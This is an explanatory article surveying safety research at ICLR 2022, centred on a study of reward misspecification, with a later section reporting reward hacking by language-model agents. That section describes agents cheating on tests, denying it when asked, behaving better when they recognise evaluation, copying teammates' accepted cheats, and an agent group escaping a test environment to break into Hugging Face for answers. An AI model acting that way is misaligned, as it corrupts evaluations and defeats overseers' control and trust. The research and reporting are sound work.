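# Safety-relevant work at ICLR 2022, the virtual conference of April 2022

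## The conference and how much of it concerned safety

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a yearly research conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. "Representations" are a neural network's internal encodings of images, text or other data. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are the three main general conferences in the field. They carry more weight than conferences in most sciences because machine-learning researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings rather than in journals. The tenth ICLR took place online from Monday 25 to Friday 29 April 2022.

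ICLR selects papers through peer review. Under its published timetable (ICLR, 2022), authors registered an abstract by 29 September 2021 and submitted the full paper by 6 October. Reviews came out on 9 November, and authors could discuss them with the reviewers and the area chair (the senior researcher responsible for the paper) until 22 November. Decisions followed on 24 January 2022. Submissions and reviews are public on OpenReview, so outsiders could read the anonymized papers months before the decisions.

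Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview* lists 3,422 submissions and 1,095 accepted papers, an acceptance rate of about 32%. Of the accepted papers, 866 were posters, 174 were spotlights (a mark of distinction) and 55 were oral presentations. Reviewers and chairs rejected 1,582 papers, authors withdrew 779, and 26 failed an initial check before review. These outcomes add up to 60 more than the listed number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is approximate.

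ICLR 2022 had no physical venue and streamed every event through its website. Attendees typed questions into a chat channel and marked others' questions they also wanted answered, and a moderator chose which to put to the speaker. Poster sessions ran in GatherTown, a virtual space in the browser where participants move an avatar up to a poster and talk by video with anyone else there. On the Thursday, poster sessions started at 1:30, 9:30 and 17:30 UTC, so most time zones had one at a reasonable hour. Peer-reviewed papers and invited talks made up the main programme. Workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single subject with their own organisers and lighter review, followed on the Friday.

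### What counts as safety

Much of the safety work at this edition concerned reinforcement learning, which was also the most common keyword in Paper Copilot's list, with 203 uses across two spellings. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Someone has to write the reward as a formula, which may leave out part of what that person wants. Doina Precup, a reinforcement-learning researcher at McGill University and DeepMind, gave one of the invited talks partly on this subject. In her abstract, she promised to discuss "the importance of rewards as a way to specify goals".

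Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually intend. ML safety is the broader family of research to which alignment belongs. Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt gave the family its best-known map in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which divides it into four parts:

- **Robustness:** keeping performance up on unusual, shifted or deliberately manipulated inputs.
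- **Monitoring:** detecting bad behaviour and unexpected functions in a model. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, belongs here, as does the search for hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.
- **Alignment:** building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, although such values are hard to specify.
- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning to reduce risks in the way people handle and deploy AI, for example through better cyberdefence.

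A narrower definition of safety work covers only research on systems that pursue goals nobody intended. One paper from the 2022 programme makes image classifiers more accurate on cartoons and paintings of objects they learned from photographs. Another, by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt, examines agents that score well on the reward they were given but badly on the one their designers wanted. Both count as safety papers under the broad definition, but only the second does under the narrow one, because a classifier that mislabels a drawing of a dog has made an error without acquiring a wrong goal.

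There is a reasonable case for the broad definition. Participants at an earlier ICLR workshop, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), saw a direct link between robustness and alignment. An agent that games its reward can be viewed as having found an adversarial example for the reward function, an input on which the function gives the wrong answer, so work on one problem might help with the other. The same participants warned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough to transfer. The broad definition therefore includes much work that is only hoped to help with alignment, but a narrow one leaves out some work that may turn out to be useful.

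Two months before the conference, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a definition of intermediate breadth in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, the last being methods by which a system learns what its objective should be. They searched a map of scientific papers, grouped by citation, for clusters containing typical keywords, then narrowed the resulting 42 clusters to eight by reading titles and abstracts. The eight held 15,197 papers: 6,154 in the robustness clusters, 5,004 in the interpretability clusters and 4,039 in the reward-learning clusters. The largest single cluster, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost exclusively with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Toner and Acharya called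 the exercise exploratory, and some reward-learning work may well sit in general reinforcement-learning clusters that they did not count. Even so, robustness was clearly the largest of the three areas in the literature that people called AI safety at the time.

### Counting the papers

The titles of the 1,095 papers that ICLR (2022) accepted give a rough measure of how much of the conference concerned safety. Under a narrow rule that counts only titles referring to systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend, one paper qualifies, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification: Mapping and Mitigating Misaligned Models* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt. That is a little under 0.1% of the total.

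A looser rule would also include work on learning, comparing or modelling what people want. That adds five papers: two on training agents from human preferences, one on comparing learned reward functions, one on modelling the systematic mistakes people make, and one on agents that learn to help others without being told the others' goals. This brings the total to six, or about 0.5%.

Searching titles for single words is less informative. "Safety" occurs in none. "Alignment" occurs in five, always in a sense other than AI safety's, such as matching word encodings across languages. "Robust" and words formed from it occur in at least 40, nearly 4% of the programme, but searching for them returns a paper on the mathematics of recovering subspaces from corrupted data and misses several on planting hidden triggers in models.

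Safety-relevant papers can also be hard to recognize by title. *Finetuned Language Models are Zero-Shot Learners* is about training language models on written instructions, which is obviously relevant to whether they do what users ask, but a newcomer couldn't tell that from the title. The counts of one and six are therefore best read as lower bounds.

People looking for alignment papers at conferences had trouble finding them at the time. In August 2021, adamShimi (2021) asked readers of LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss alignment, *What are good alignment conference papers?* The only answer came from Hendrycks, who listed papers he had worked on and sorted them under robustness, monitoring, alignment and "foresight".

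That autumn, with the ICLR submissions under review, Hendrycks started a newsletter to bring empirical safety research to ordinary machine-learning researchers. The first issue, ML Safety Newsletter's *[MLSN #1]: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, gives a good idea of what a sympathetic, well-informed reader could find. It discusses three papers at some length and links to about a dozen more. Two of the three, the one on recognising cartoons and paintings and the one by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, later appeared in ICLR's list of accepted papers. The third, TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, is not in that list. The linked papers range more widely and include an analysis of security flaws in code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

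The robustness and monitoring headings each have one featured paper and four links. Alignment has one featured paper and two links, one to a study of how models may acquire incentives to influence their users and the other to work on safe exploration in 3D environments. Hendrycks had every reason to be generous, as he was trying to build a community, but he listed only three items under alignment, and they may not all have been ICLR submissions.

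### The share of safety papers since

A 2026 forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, allows the 2022 figure to be compared with those for other years. The post used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards by title and abstract. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: AI safety ("frontier & misalignment"); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then placed each safety paper in one of 17 subfields.

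| Conference year | Papers on safety | Safety as a share of the total | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

These totals cover all three conferences, whose shares the authors describe as similar. If ICLR 2022 was close to the average, it had ten or eleven safety papers. That is more than the title count because the model classified papers by their abstracts as well as their titles, and because its safety class is wider than alignment in the narrow sense. The largest subfield in that class from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness.

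The exact figure for 2022 is uncertain. The authors concede that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and with only 48 safety papers that year, ten borderline decisions would move the share by a fifth of a percentage point. Such errors are too small to explain the trend. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of accepted papers grew about two and a half times, while the number of safety papers grew more than fifteen times, most sharply from 2023 to 2024.

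Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023 and is the largest subfield over the whole period, with 657 papers, ahead of alignment training with 457. Work on scheming and deception by AI systems grew from almost none to 34 papers. Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the study's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved.

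*The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The forum post's figures for 2019 to 2022 give a lower share, 0.7% (114 of 16,042 papers).

Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety. The observatory's prominent clusters of safety research include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, whereas the forum post puts fairness and explainability in separate classes, outside safety. In a later update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the observatory says that it uses "a very broad definition" and tries to capture all related work. It trained a model to find the articles and warns that the model sometimes includes papers that do not belong.

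The two estimates also cover different bodies of work, so neither can be used to correct the other. ETO counted articles from across the scientific literature with an English title or abstract. The forum post covers only three selective conferences and leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much alignment research appears. The forum post is the better guide to how much of ICLR 2022 dealt with safety, because it classified the conference's own papers.

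### Workshops and social events

Workshops are easier to start than a new area of the main programme, so a young field often appears there first. None of the 20 entries in ICLR's *Workshops* (2022) has "alignment" or "AI safety" in its title. Several deal with methods, such as geometric representations or graphs for language processing, and others with applications, including drug discovery, program code, and earth and space science. Two concern African languages and machine learning in developing countries.

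Three workshops were related to safety in the broad sense. Socially Responsible Machine Learning covered fairness, privacy and robustness, and Setting up ML Evaluation Standards to Accelerate Progress dealt with how researchers test their claims. The third was PAIR^2Struct, which stands for privacy, accountability, interpretability, robustness and reasoning on structured data, such as networks, images and text. Its organisers wanted researchers from machine learning, security and healthcare to examine the limits of existing definitions of these principles, and how the principles interact, in high-stakes applications. They were concerned with accountable and ethical use, and the workshop's description does not mention the possibility that a system might pursue a goal of its own.

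ICLR had no safety workshop in 2022, but it had held one before. In 2019 the Future of Life Institute reported on an ICLR workshop called Safe ML, where a panel on research priorities recommended complex environments for testing value alignment. One example was asking an agent to build new structures in the game Minecraft without touching the existing ones.

Safety was similarly absent from the socials, the informal gatherings that attendees organise around a shared interest. ICLR held one on Monday, about AI for renewable energy, alongside events for Latin American researchers and for women in machine learning. Thursday's three socials were for the Korean research community, people interested in machine learning in developing nations, and anyone who wanted to give better presentations.

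Unlike ICLR, NeurIPS, held at the end of the same year, had an ML Safety workshop, built on the four-part scheme of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a leading machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, openly and as a main theme. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained well how their work related to existential risk and engaged with the existing arguments. The size of the prizes suggests that the organisers did not expect such discussion to arise unprompted.

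The same conference had a safety social. Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022), in *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, invited people to discuss subjects such as concrete threat models, interpretability and AI governance. Similar meetings drew more than 200 people at NeurIPS and more than 150 at ICML in 2023, according to Mazeika and Krueger's *ML Safety Social*, which announced a gathering at ICLR 2024. For ICLR 2025, the organisers also planned a panel discussion and expected at least 150 people.

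## The study of reward misspecification by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt

Researchers had for years collected examples of reward hacking, in which an agent games a flawed reward. In one example, retold by Skalse, Howe and colleagues in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a boat in a racing game spins in circles picking up bonus items instead of following the course. Such anecdotes show that reward hacking happens, but not when to expect it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for the conditions that lead to it by deliberately giving agents flawed rewards and varying how capable the agents were.

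Their method needs two scores for every task: the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward, a substitute that is easier to measure. The agent trains only on the proxy. A mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Outside the laboratory, designers don't have a formula for the true reward, or they would train on it. Pan and his co-authors wrote formulas for both, so they could grade each agent on the true reward even though it had trained only on the proxy.

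They used four simulated environments. In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among many that drive like humans. In the COVID simulation, it tightens or relaxes social restrictions in response to test results. The third agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the fourth plays Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river and shooting enemies.

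Across these environments the researchers designed nine proxies, with three kinds of error:

- Misweighting: the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. A traffic proxy might care about both travel time and harsh acceleration, but penalise the acceleration too little.
- Ontological error: the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commute time.
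- Scope error: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period, for example by monitoring speed only near a junction.

The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network and the number of training steps. In the traffic simulation they also changed how finely an agent could adjust its acceleration, and in the COVID simulation they changed how much of the population took random tests, which determined how well the agent could observe the epidemic.

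### The car that never merges

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward depends on average commute time and the proxy on average speed, which seem nearly equivalent. Small networks learned to let the car on the ramp merge, but larger ones learned to stop it there, because a merging car slows the more numerous cars already on the highway.

An invented example shows how stopping one car can raise the average speed, which is the proxy, while making the average commute longer. Suppose ten cars all drive at 20 metres per second on a road 1,000 metres long, so each commute takes 50 seconds. If one car stops on the ramp and the other nine speed up to 25 metres per second, the average speed rises to 9 × 25 / 10 = 22.5. The nine cars now need only 40 seconds each, but the stopped car never arrives. Once it has waited ten minutes, the average commute, counting that wait, is already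 96 seconds, and it keeps rising.

The larger network was better than the small one at raising average speed, which was its task, but the best way to do that was one the designer would have rejected.

### Results and phase transitions

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable. In four of the five, it dropped sharply at a capability threshold where behaviour also changed in kind, which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call a phase transition. Two examples are the agent that stopped the car on the ramp and the COVID agent whose proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.

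Increasing other capabilities could also do harm. Traffic agents with finer control over acceleration earned about the same proxy reward as agents with coarse control, but less true reward. More testing in the COVID simulation had a similar but weaker effect.

In the glucose case, the decline was gradual instead. The proxy was the patient's medical risk from unhealthy glucose levels, and the true reward was based on treatment costs of $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, and total costs rose. At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. An extra 20 units a day (an invented figure) would cost $2,336 a year, which would be recovered only by preventing about 1.7 visits a year.

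In a Riverraid case, by contrast, the proxy and the true reward moved together. A flawed reward is therefore not enough to produce hacking. Training must also find a behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

A developer might try to identify dangerous proxies in advance by running a policy and checking whether episodes with a high proxy reward also have a high true reward. Pan and colleagues computed this correlation over 30 rollouts, which are complete runs of a policy in its environment. Only the highway-merge case had a negative correlation. Hacking also occurred where the correlation was positive, so a proxy can pass this test and still fail once an agent optimises it.

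Phase transitions make AI systems harder to monitor. A developer who tests a series of small models may see the proxy and true rewards rise together and expect the trend to continue. If the next model is beyond the threshold, that forecast fails without warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep such systems safe, and that developers also need ways to detect a policy that has started to behave badly.

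### Polynomaly, a test for detectors

To encourage work on such methods, they proposed a task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, whose behaviour people have already accepted, and an unknown policy. It must score how likely the unknown policy is to be problematic. The benchmark has 74 labelled policies, 38 of them problematic.

The baseline detectors compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to each possible action in the same situation. If *p* is the trusted policy's distribution over actions and *q* the unknown one's, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

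JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½ (p + q) and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log(p / m).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and the formula averages the distances of *p* and *q* from their midpoint. The second measure is

H(p, q) = ½ Σ (√p − √q)².

The paper calls this the Hellinger distance, though most textbooks give that name to its square root. Both measures are zero when the policies act identically. In an invented example, the trusted policy brakes with probability 0.1 and accelerates with probability 0.9, and the unknown policy does the reverse. The Jensen-Shannon distance is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and the paper's Hellinger distance is exactly 0.4.

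Pan and colleagues judged the detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Results ranged from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one part of the benchmark.

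The detectors measure only how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so they may also flag a policy that has found a better way of doing the task. A score of 45.2% is slightly worse than guessing. The task was useful mainly for showing that the obvious methods were unreliable.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The experiments show that greater capability can lower the true reward while the proxy rises, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. The researchers chose all nine proxies themselves and were looking for failures, so five in nine is not an estimate of the failure rate for rewards that engineers write in good faith. All four tasks were simulations, and the networks were small for the time. One author labeled the policies in Polynomaly as problematic or acceptable, and another person might have labeled some of them differently.

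The phase transitions deserve particular caution because Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained only a few sizes of network in each case. A steep fall between two neighbouring sizes might look like a gradual slope if there were five more sizes in between. The sharpness may also depend on the measure plotted. In the ten-car example, one car that never arrives can raise the average commute time without limit, but it would lower the share of cars arriving only from 100% to 90%. This objection applies more to the size of the drop than to the change in behaviour, because letting a car merge and holding it on the ramp are different strategies on any measure.

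Which reward should count as the true one is also debatable. In the glucose case, the agent made its patient healthier at greater expense, which many patients and doctors would welcome. Later researchers who reused the environment made health the true reward and used a proxy that rewarded cheaper treatment.

### Two attempts at a definition

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt identified reward hacking by its results and did not define it mathematically. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition at NeurIPS 2022. They described the earlier paper as purely empirical and as the first peer-reviewed work they knew of that focused specifically on reward hacking.

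Under their definition, two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. If the proxy counts only the attic, it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the second outcome is twice as good.

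Their main theorem shows that when every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because such policies can change by tiny amounts in any direction. If the two rewards rank any policies differently, some small change will increase one reward and decrease the other. Safe and informative proxies do exist when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies.

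This definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledged. It counts reversals that no training run would reach, and it counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward against the proxy as much as the opposite. They remarked that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A proxy can therefore be hackable without leading to hacking, which is consistent with the four cases in the 2022 experiments where the true reward did not fall.

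Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a more practical definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, which appeared at ICLR 2025. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less of the true reward than the base policy.

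This also explains why a positive correlation gave so little protection in 2022. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Hardly anyone stops indefinitely on a ramp, so ordinary driving gives almost no information about what happens when someone does. Optimisation pushes the agent into these unusual situations. The sign of the correlation can also depend on whose behaviour one samples. It was positive for average speed under the human driving model, but negative in the highway-merge test by Pan and his co-authors.

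The remedy follows from the definition. The agent maximises its proxy reward minus a penalty for straying from the base policy:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base).

Here J(π, R̃) is the proxy reward of policy π, and μ is the occupancy measure, meaning how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. The χ² term grows quickly when the agent visits situations that are rare under the base policy. The penalty weight λ should be larger when the correlation between the rewards is weaker.

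Developers of language models already use a related penalty, but it compares only the probabilities of actions, not their effects. This can fail, as the glucose simulation shows, because a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the base policy by that measure, and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over time.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried both penalties on three of the 2022 environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Values nearer zero are better.

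| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with the usual action penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with the χ² occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, hacking was severe in all three. The occupancy penalty prevented it and recovered most of the possible gain for glucose, but little of it for the pandemic. The penalty weight is hard to choose in practice because the ideal value depends on the correlation with a true reward that the developer cannot measure directly.

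### Reward hacking in language models

In 2022 most examples of reward misspecification came from games and simulators. Developers have since used reinforcement learning extensively on large language models, often with automatic tests as the reward, and the same failure has appeared in commercial products.

One case at OpenAI closely resembles the 2022 experiments because the error was in the training reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on it mentioned these creatures more often. OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, with the comic and unintended result that several became fixated on the subject.

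Coding agents hack in more consequential ways. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in 2025 that recent frontier models were doing so. MIRI reproduces a comparison of prompts in which the hacking rate was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer had probably intended.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) covers more models and also compares a proxy with a true reward. An agent tries to improve a prediction program's score on public data, which contain a planted shortcut, and the researchers then score the program on hidden data without the shortcut. Across seven frontier agents, 57.1% of runs involved hacking. An explicit rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the agents usually showed in their transcripts that they had noticed the problem with their method. Because the researchers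 planted the shortcuts as bait, these rates do not show how often agents hack in ordinary work.

Task difficulty also matters. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models repair tasks from real software projects. Nearly every model tried to find the existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest tasks. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

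Hacking can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need for it. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

The 2022 study used one agent per experiment, so it could not examine whether reward hacking spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection did not reliably stop the spread, as 34% of agents still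 cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat.

It is less clear whether hacking grows with capability, as it often did in the simulations. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a variant of it with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%, which suggests that training is a cause. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, because tests define and elicit hacking in different ways.

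Recent results also contradict a simple upward trend. On the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 18.6% and 62.8%. Strong models can evidently have low rates, at least on this test, which has 25 scenarios. In one, which Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent told to free storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

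Low cheating rates may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative. If the effect is real, a model that guesses it is being tested could look more honest than it is in ordinary use.

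Direct evidence of reward hacking in ordinary use is still poor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who had no trouble rarely submit one, so the collection cannot show how common the problem is.

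A test can still do real harm. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

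## Other safety-relevant papers and the talk on interpretability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt could measure reward hacking because they had written down the true reward themselves. Outside such experiments, developers have to infer what people want from their behaviour, judgements or instructions. Several other ICLR 2022 papers dealt with this problem. Others dealt with robustness and interpretability, which count as safety only under the broad definition.

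Only two of the research groups described here connected their conference papers with alignment. One worked on altruistic agents and the other on comparing learned rewards. The remaining groups presented their work as human modelling, generalisation, robustness or interpretability, and other people classed it as safety research.

### Modelling people's mistakes

To infer someone's goals from their actions, a system needs a model of how people act, including how they go wrong. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, in which people mostly choose well but make random errors. For a trajectory τ, which is a complete sequence of situations and actions,

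p(τ) ∝ exp(β R(τ)).

R(τ) is the total reward of the sequence, with later rewards discounted, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at high β they almost always choose the best sequence.

Boltzmann rationality treats each error as independent of earlier ones, although people's errors are often habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days running. The model still predicts the best route for the fifth day, because it assumes that past actions don't help predict future ones once the current situation is known.

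Their remedy is to apply the same formula to policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. A policy covers every situation the person might meet, so each observed action changes the predictions for later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a walker takes the long route on either 90% or 10% of days, and that the formula gives these two habits probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The forecast for the long route starts at 26%, rises to 65% after the walker has taken it once, and reaches 90% after four days.

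There are too many real policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network with an extra random input, each value of which produces a different policy. Training pushes these policies to earn a high reward and to differ from one another. This training needs no human data, as long as the researchers know the reward.

They tested the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model had to predict a player's next action in recordings of real people playing in three kitchen layouts. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human players, although its only human data came from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

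Agents trained to cook with partners drawn from the new model also did better in all three layouts than agents trained with Boltzmann rationality, though the partner in this test was a program that imitated people. Agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that could not, so adapting to the partner does not seem to explain the gain. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

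Such a model matters for alignment because it can also be used to infer reward from behaviour. A system that treats a habit as a preference will infer the wrong goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expected their model to help with this inference but left it to later work. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposed the simpler change of letting β vary between situations.

### Helping without knowing the goal

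In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an agent to help another agent, the leader, by giving the leader more choices, without inferring the leader's goals.

The idea comes from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Safety researchers usually see this as a danger, because a system with almost any goal might then seek power. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead reasoned that if options are useful for almost any goal, giving someone more of them will usually help that person.

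They measured the leader's choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice: the number of different states the leader can reach in *n* steps.
- Entropic choice: the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps, H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of ending in state *s*. Unlike a simple count, this takes account of how likely each state is.
- Immediate choice: the entropy of the leader's next action, which is much cheaper to compute.

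A leader's immediate choice is log 4, or about 1.39, if it is equally likely to move in any of four directions, and zero if it has only one possible move. The helper learns to maximise the leader's choice over time, giving less weight to later steps.

In the simplest test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to do this without any reward for the apple. In another layout, the apple was in a dead end, and a helper with a short horizon blocked the way in because the leader would have few options there. This closely resembles reward hacking, because having more options is a proxy for the leader's success, and the helper preserved the leader's options by keeping it from the apple. A longer horizon solved the problem in this layout, but a designer might not know in advance how long the horizon needs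 to be.

The helper did well in two more complex games. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper ended up about as useful as an agent trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from pursuers better than agents trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the leader's choice gives feedback at every step, while the ordinary penalty arrives only when a pursuer catches the leader.

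In both games the researchers calculated how much choice the leader had directly from its policy. A helper working with a person would have to estimate this by watching them, which is harder. Franzmeyer and colleagues described altruistic behaviour as a possible step towards value alignment, but acknowledged that giving another agent more choice does not guarantee helping it.

### Checking a learned reward

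In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person compares pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict which clip the person will prefer. ICLR's accepted papers include two on this method: *SURF*, which aims to reduce the human feedback needed, and *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*.

Developers need a way to check whether a learned reward is correct. They usually train a policy on it and score that policy with the true reward, but a poor score may come from a flawed reward or from poor training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Adam Gleave and colleagues, ICLR 2021) proposed comparing the two rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) developed a successor called DARD.

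The comparison is difficult because two rewards can have different values and still favour the same behaviour. If a designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, the best policy stays the same. EPIC and DARD both remove such additions and then calculate

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two cleaned rewards. D is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

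EPIC cleans a reward by averaging it over moves between randomly paired states, many of which are impossible. One such move would be a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has had no training data on such moves, so its values there are arbitrary. DARD uses a model of the environment to restrict the averages to moves that could happen, or nearly so:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

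*A* is a random action, and *S′* and *S″* are states that could follow from *s* and *s′*.

Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on steering between bouncing balls and on a simulated robot arm. The table shows each learned reward's distance from the true reward, and the average true reward earned by a policy trained on that learned reward.

| Task and source of the learned reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True reward earned |
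|---|---|---|---|
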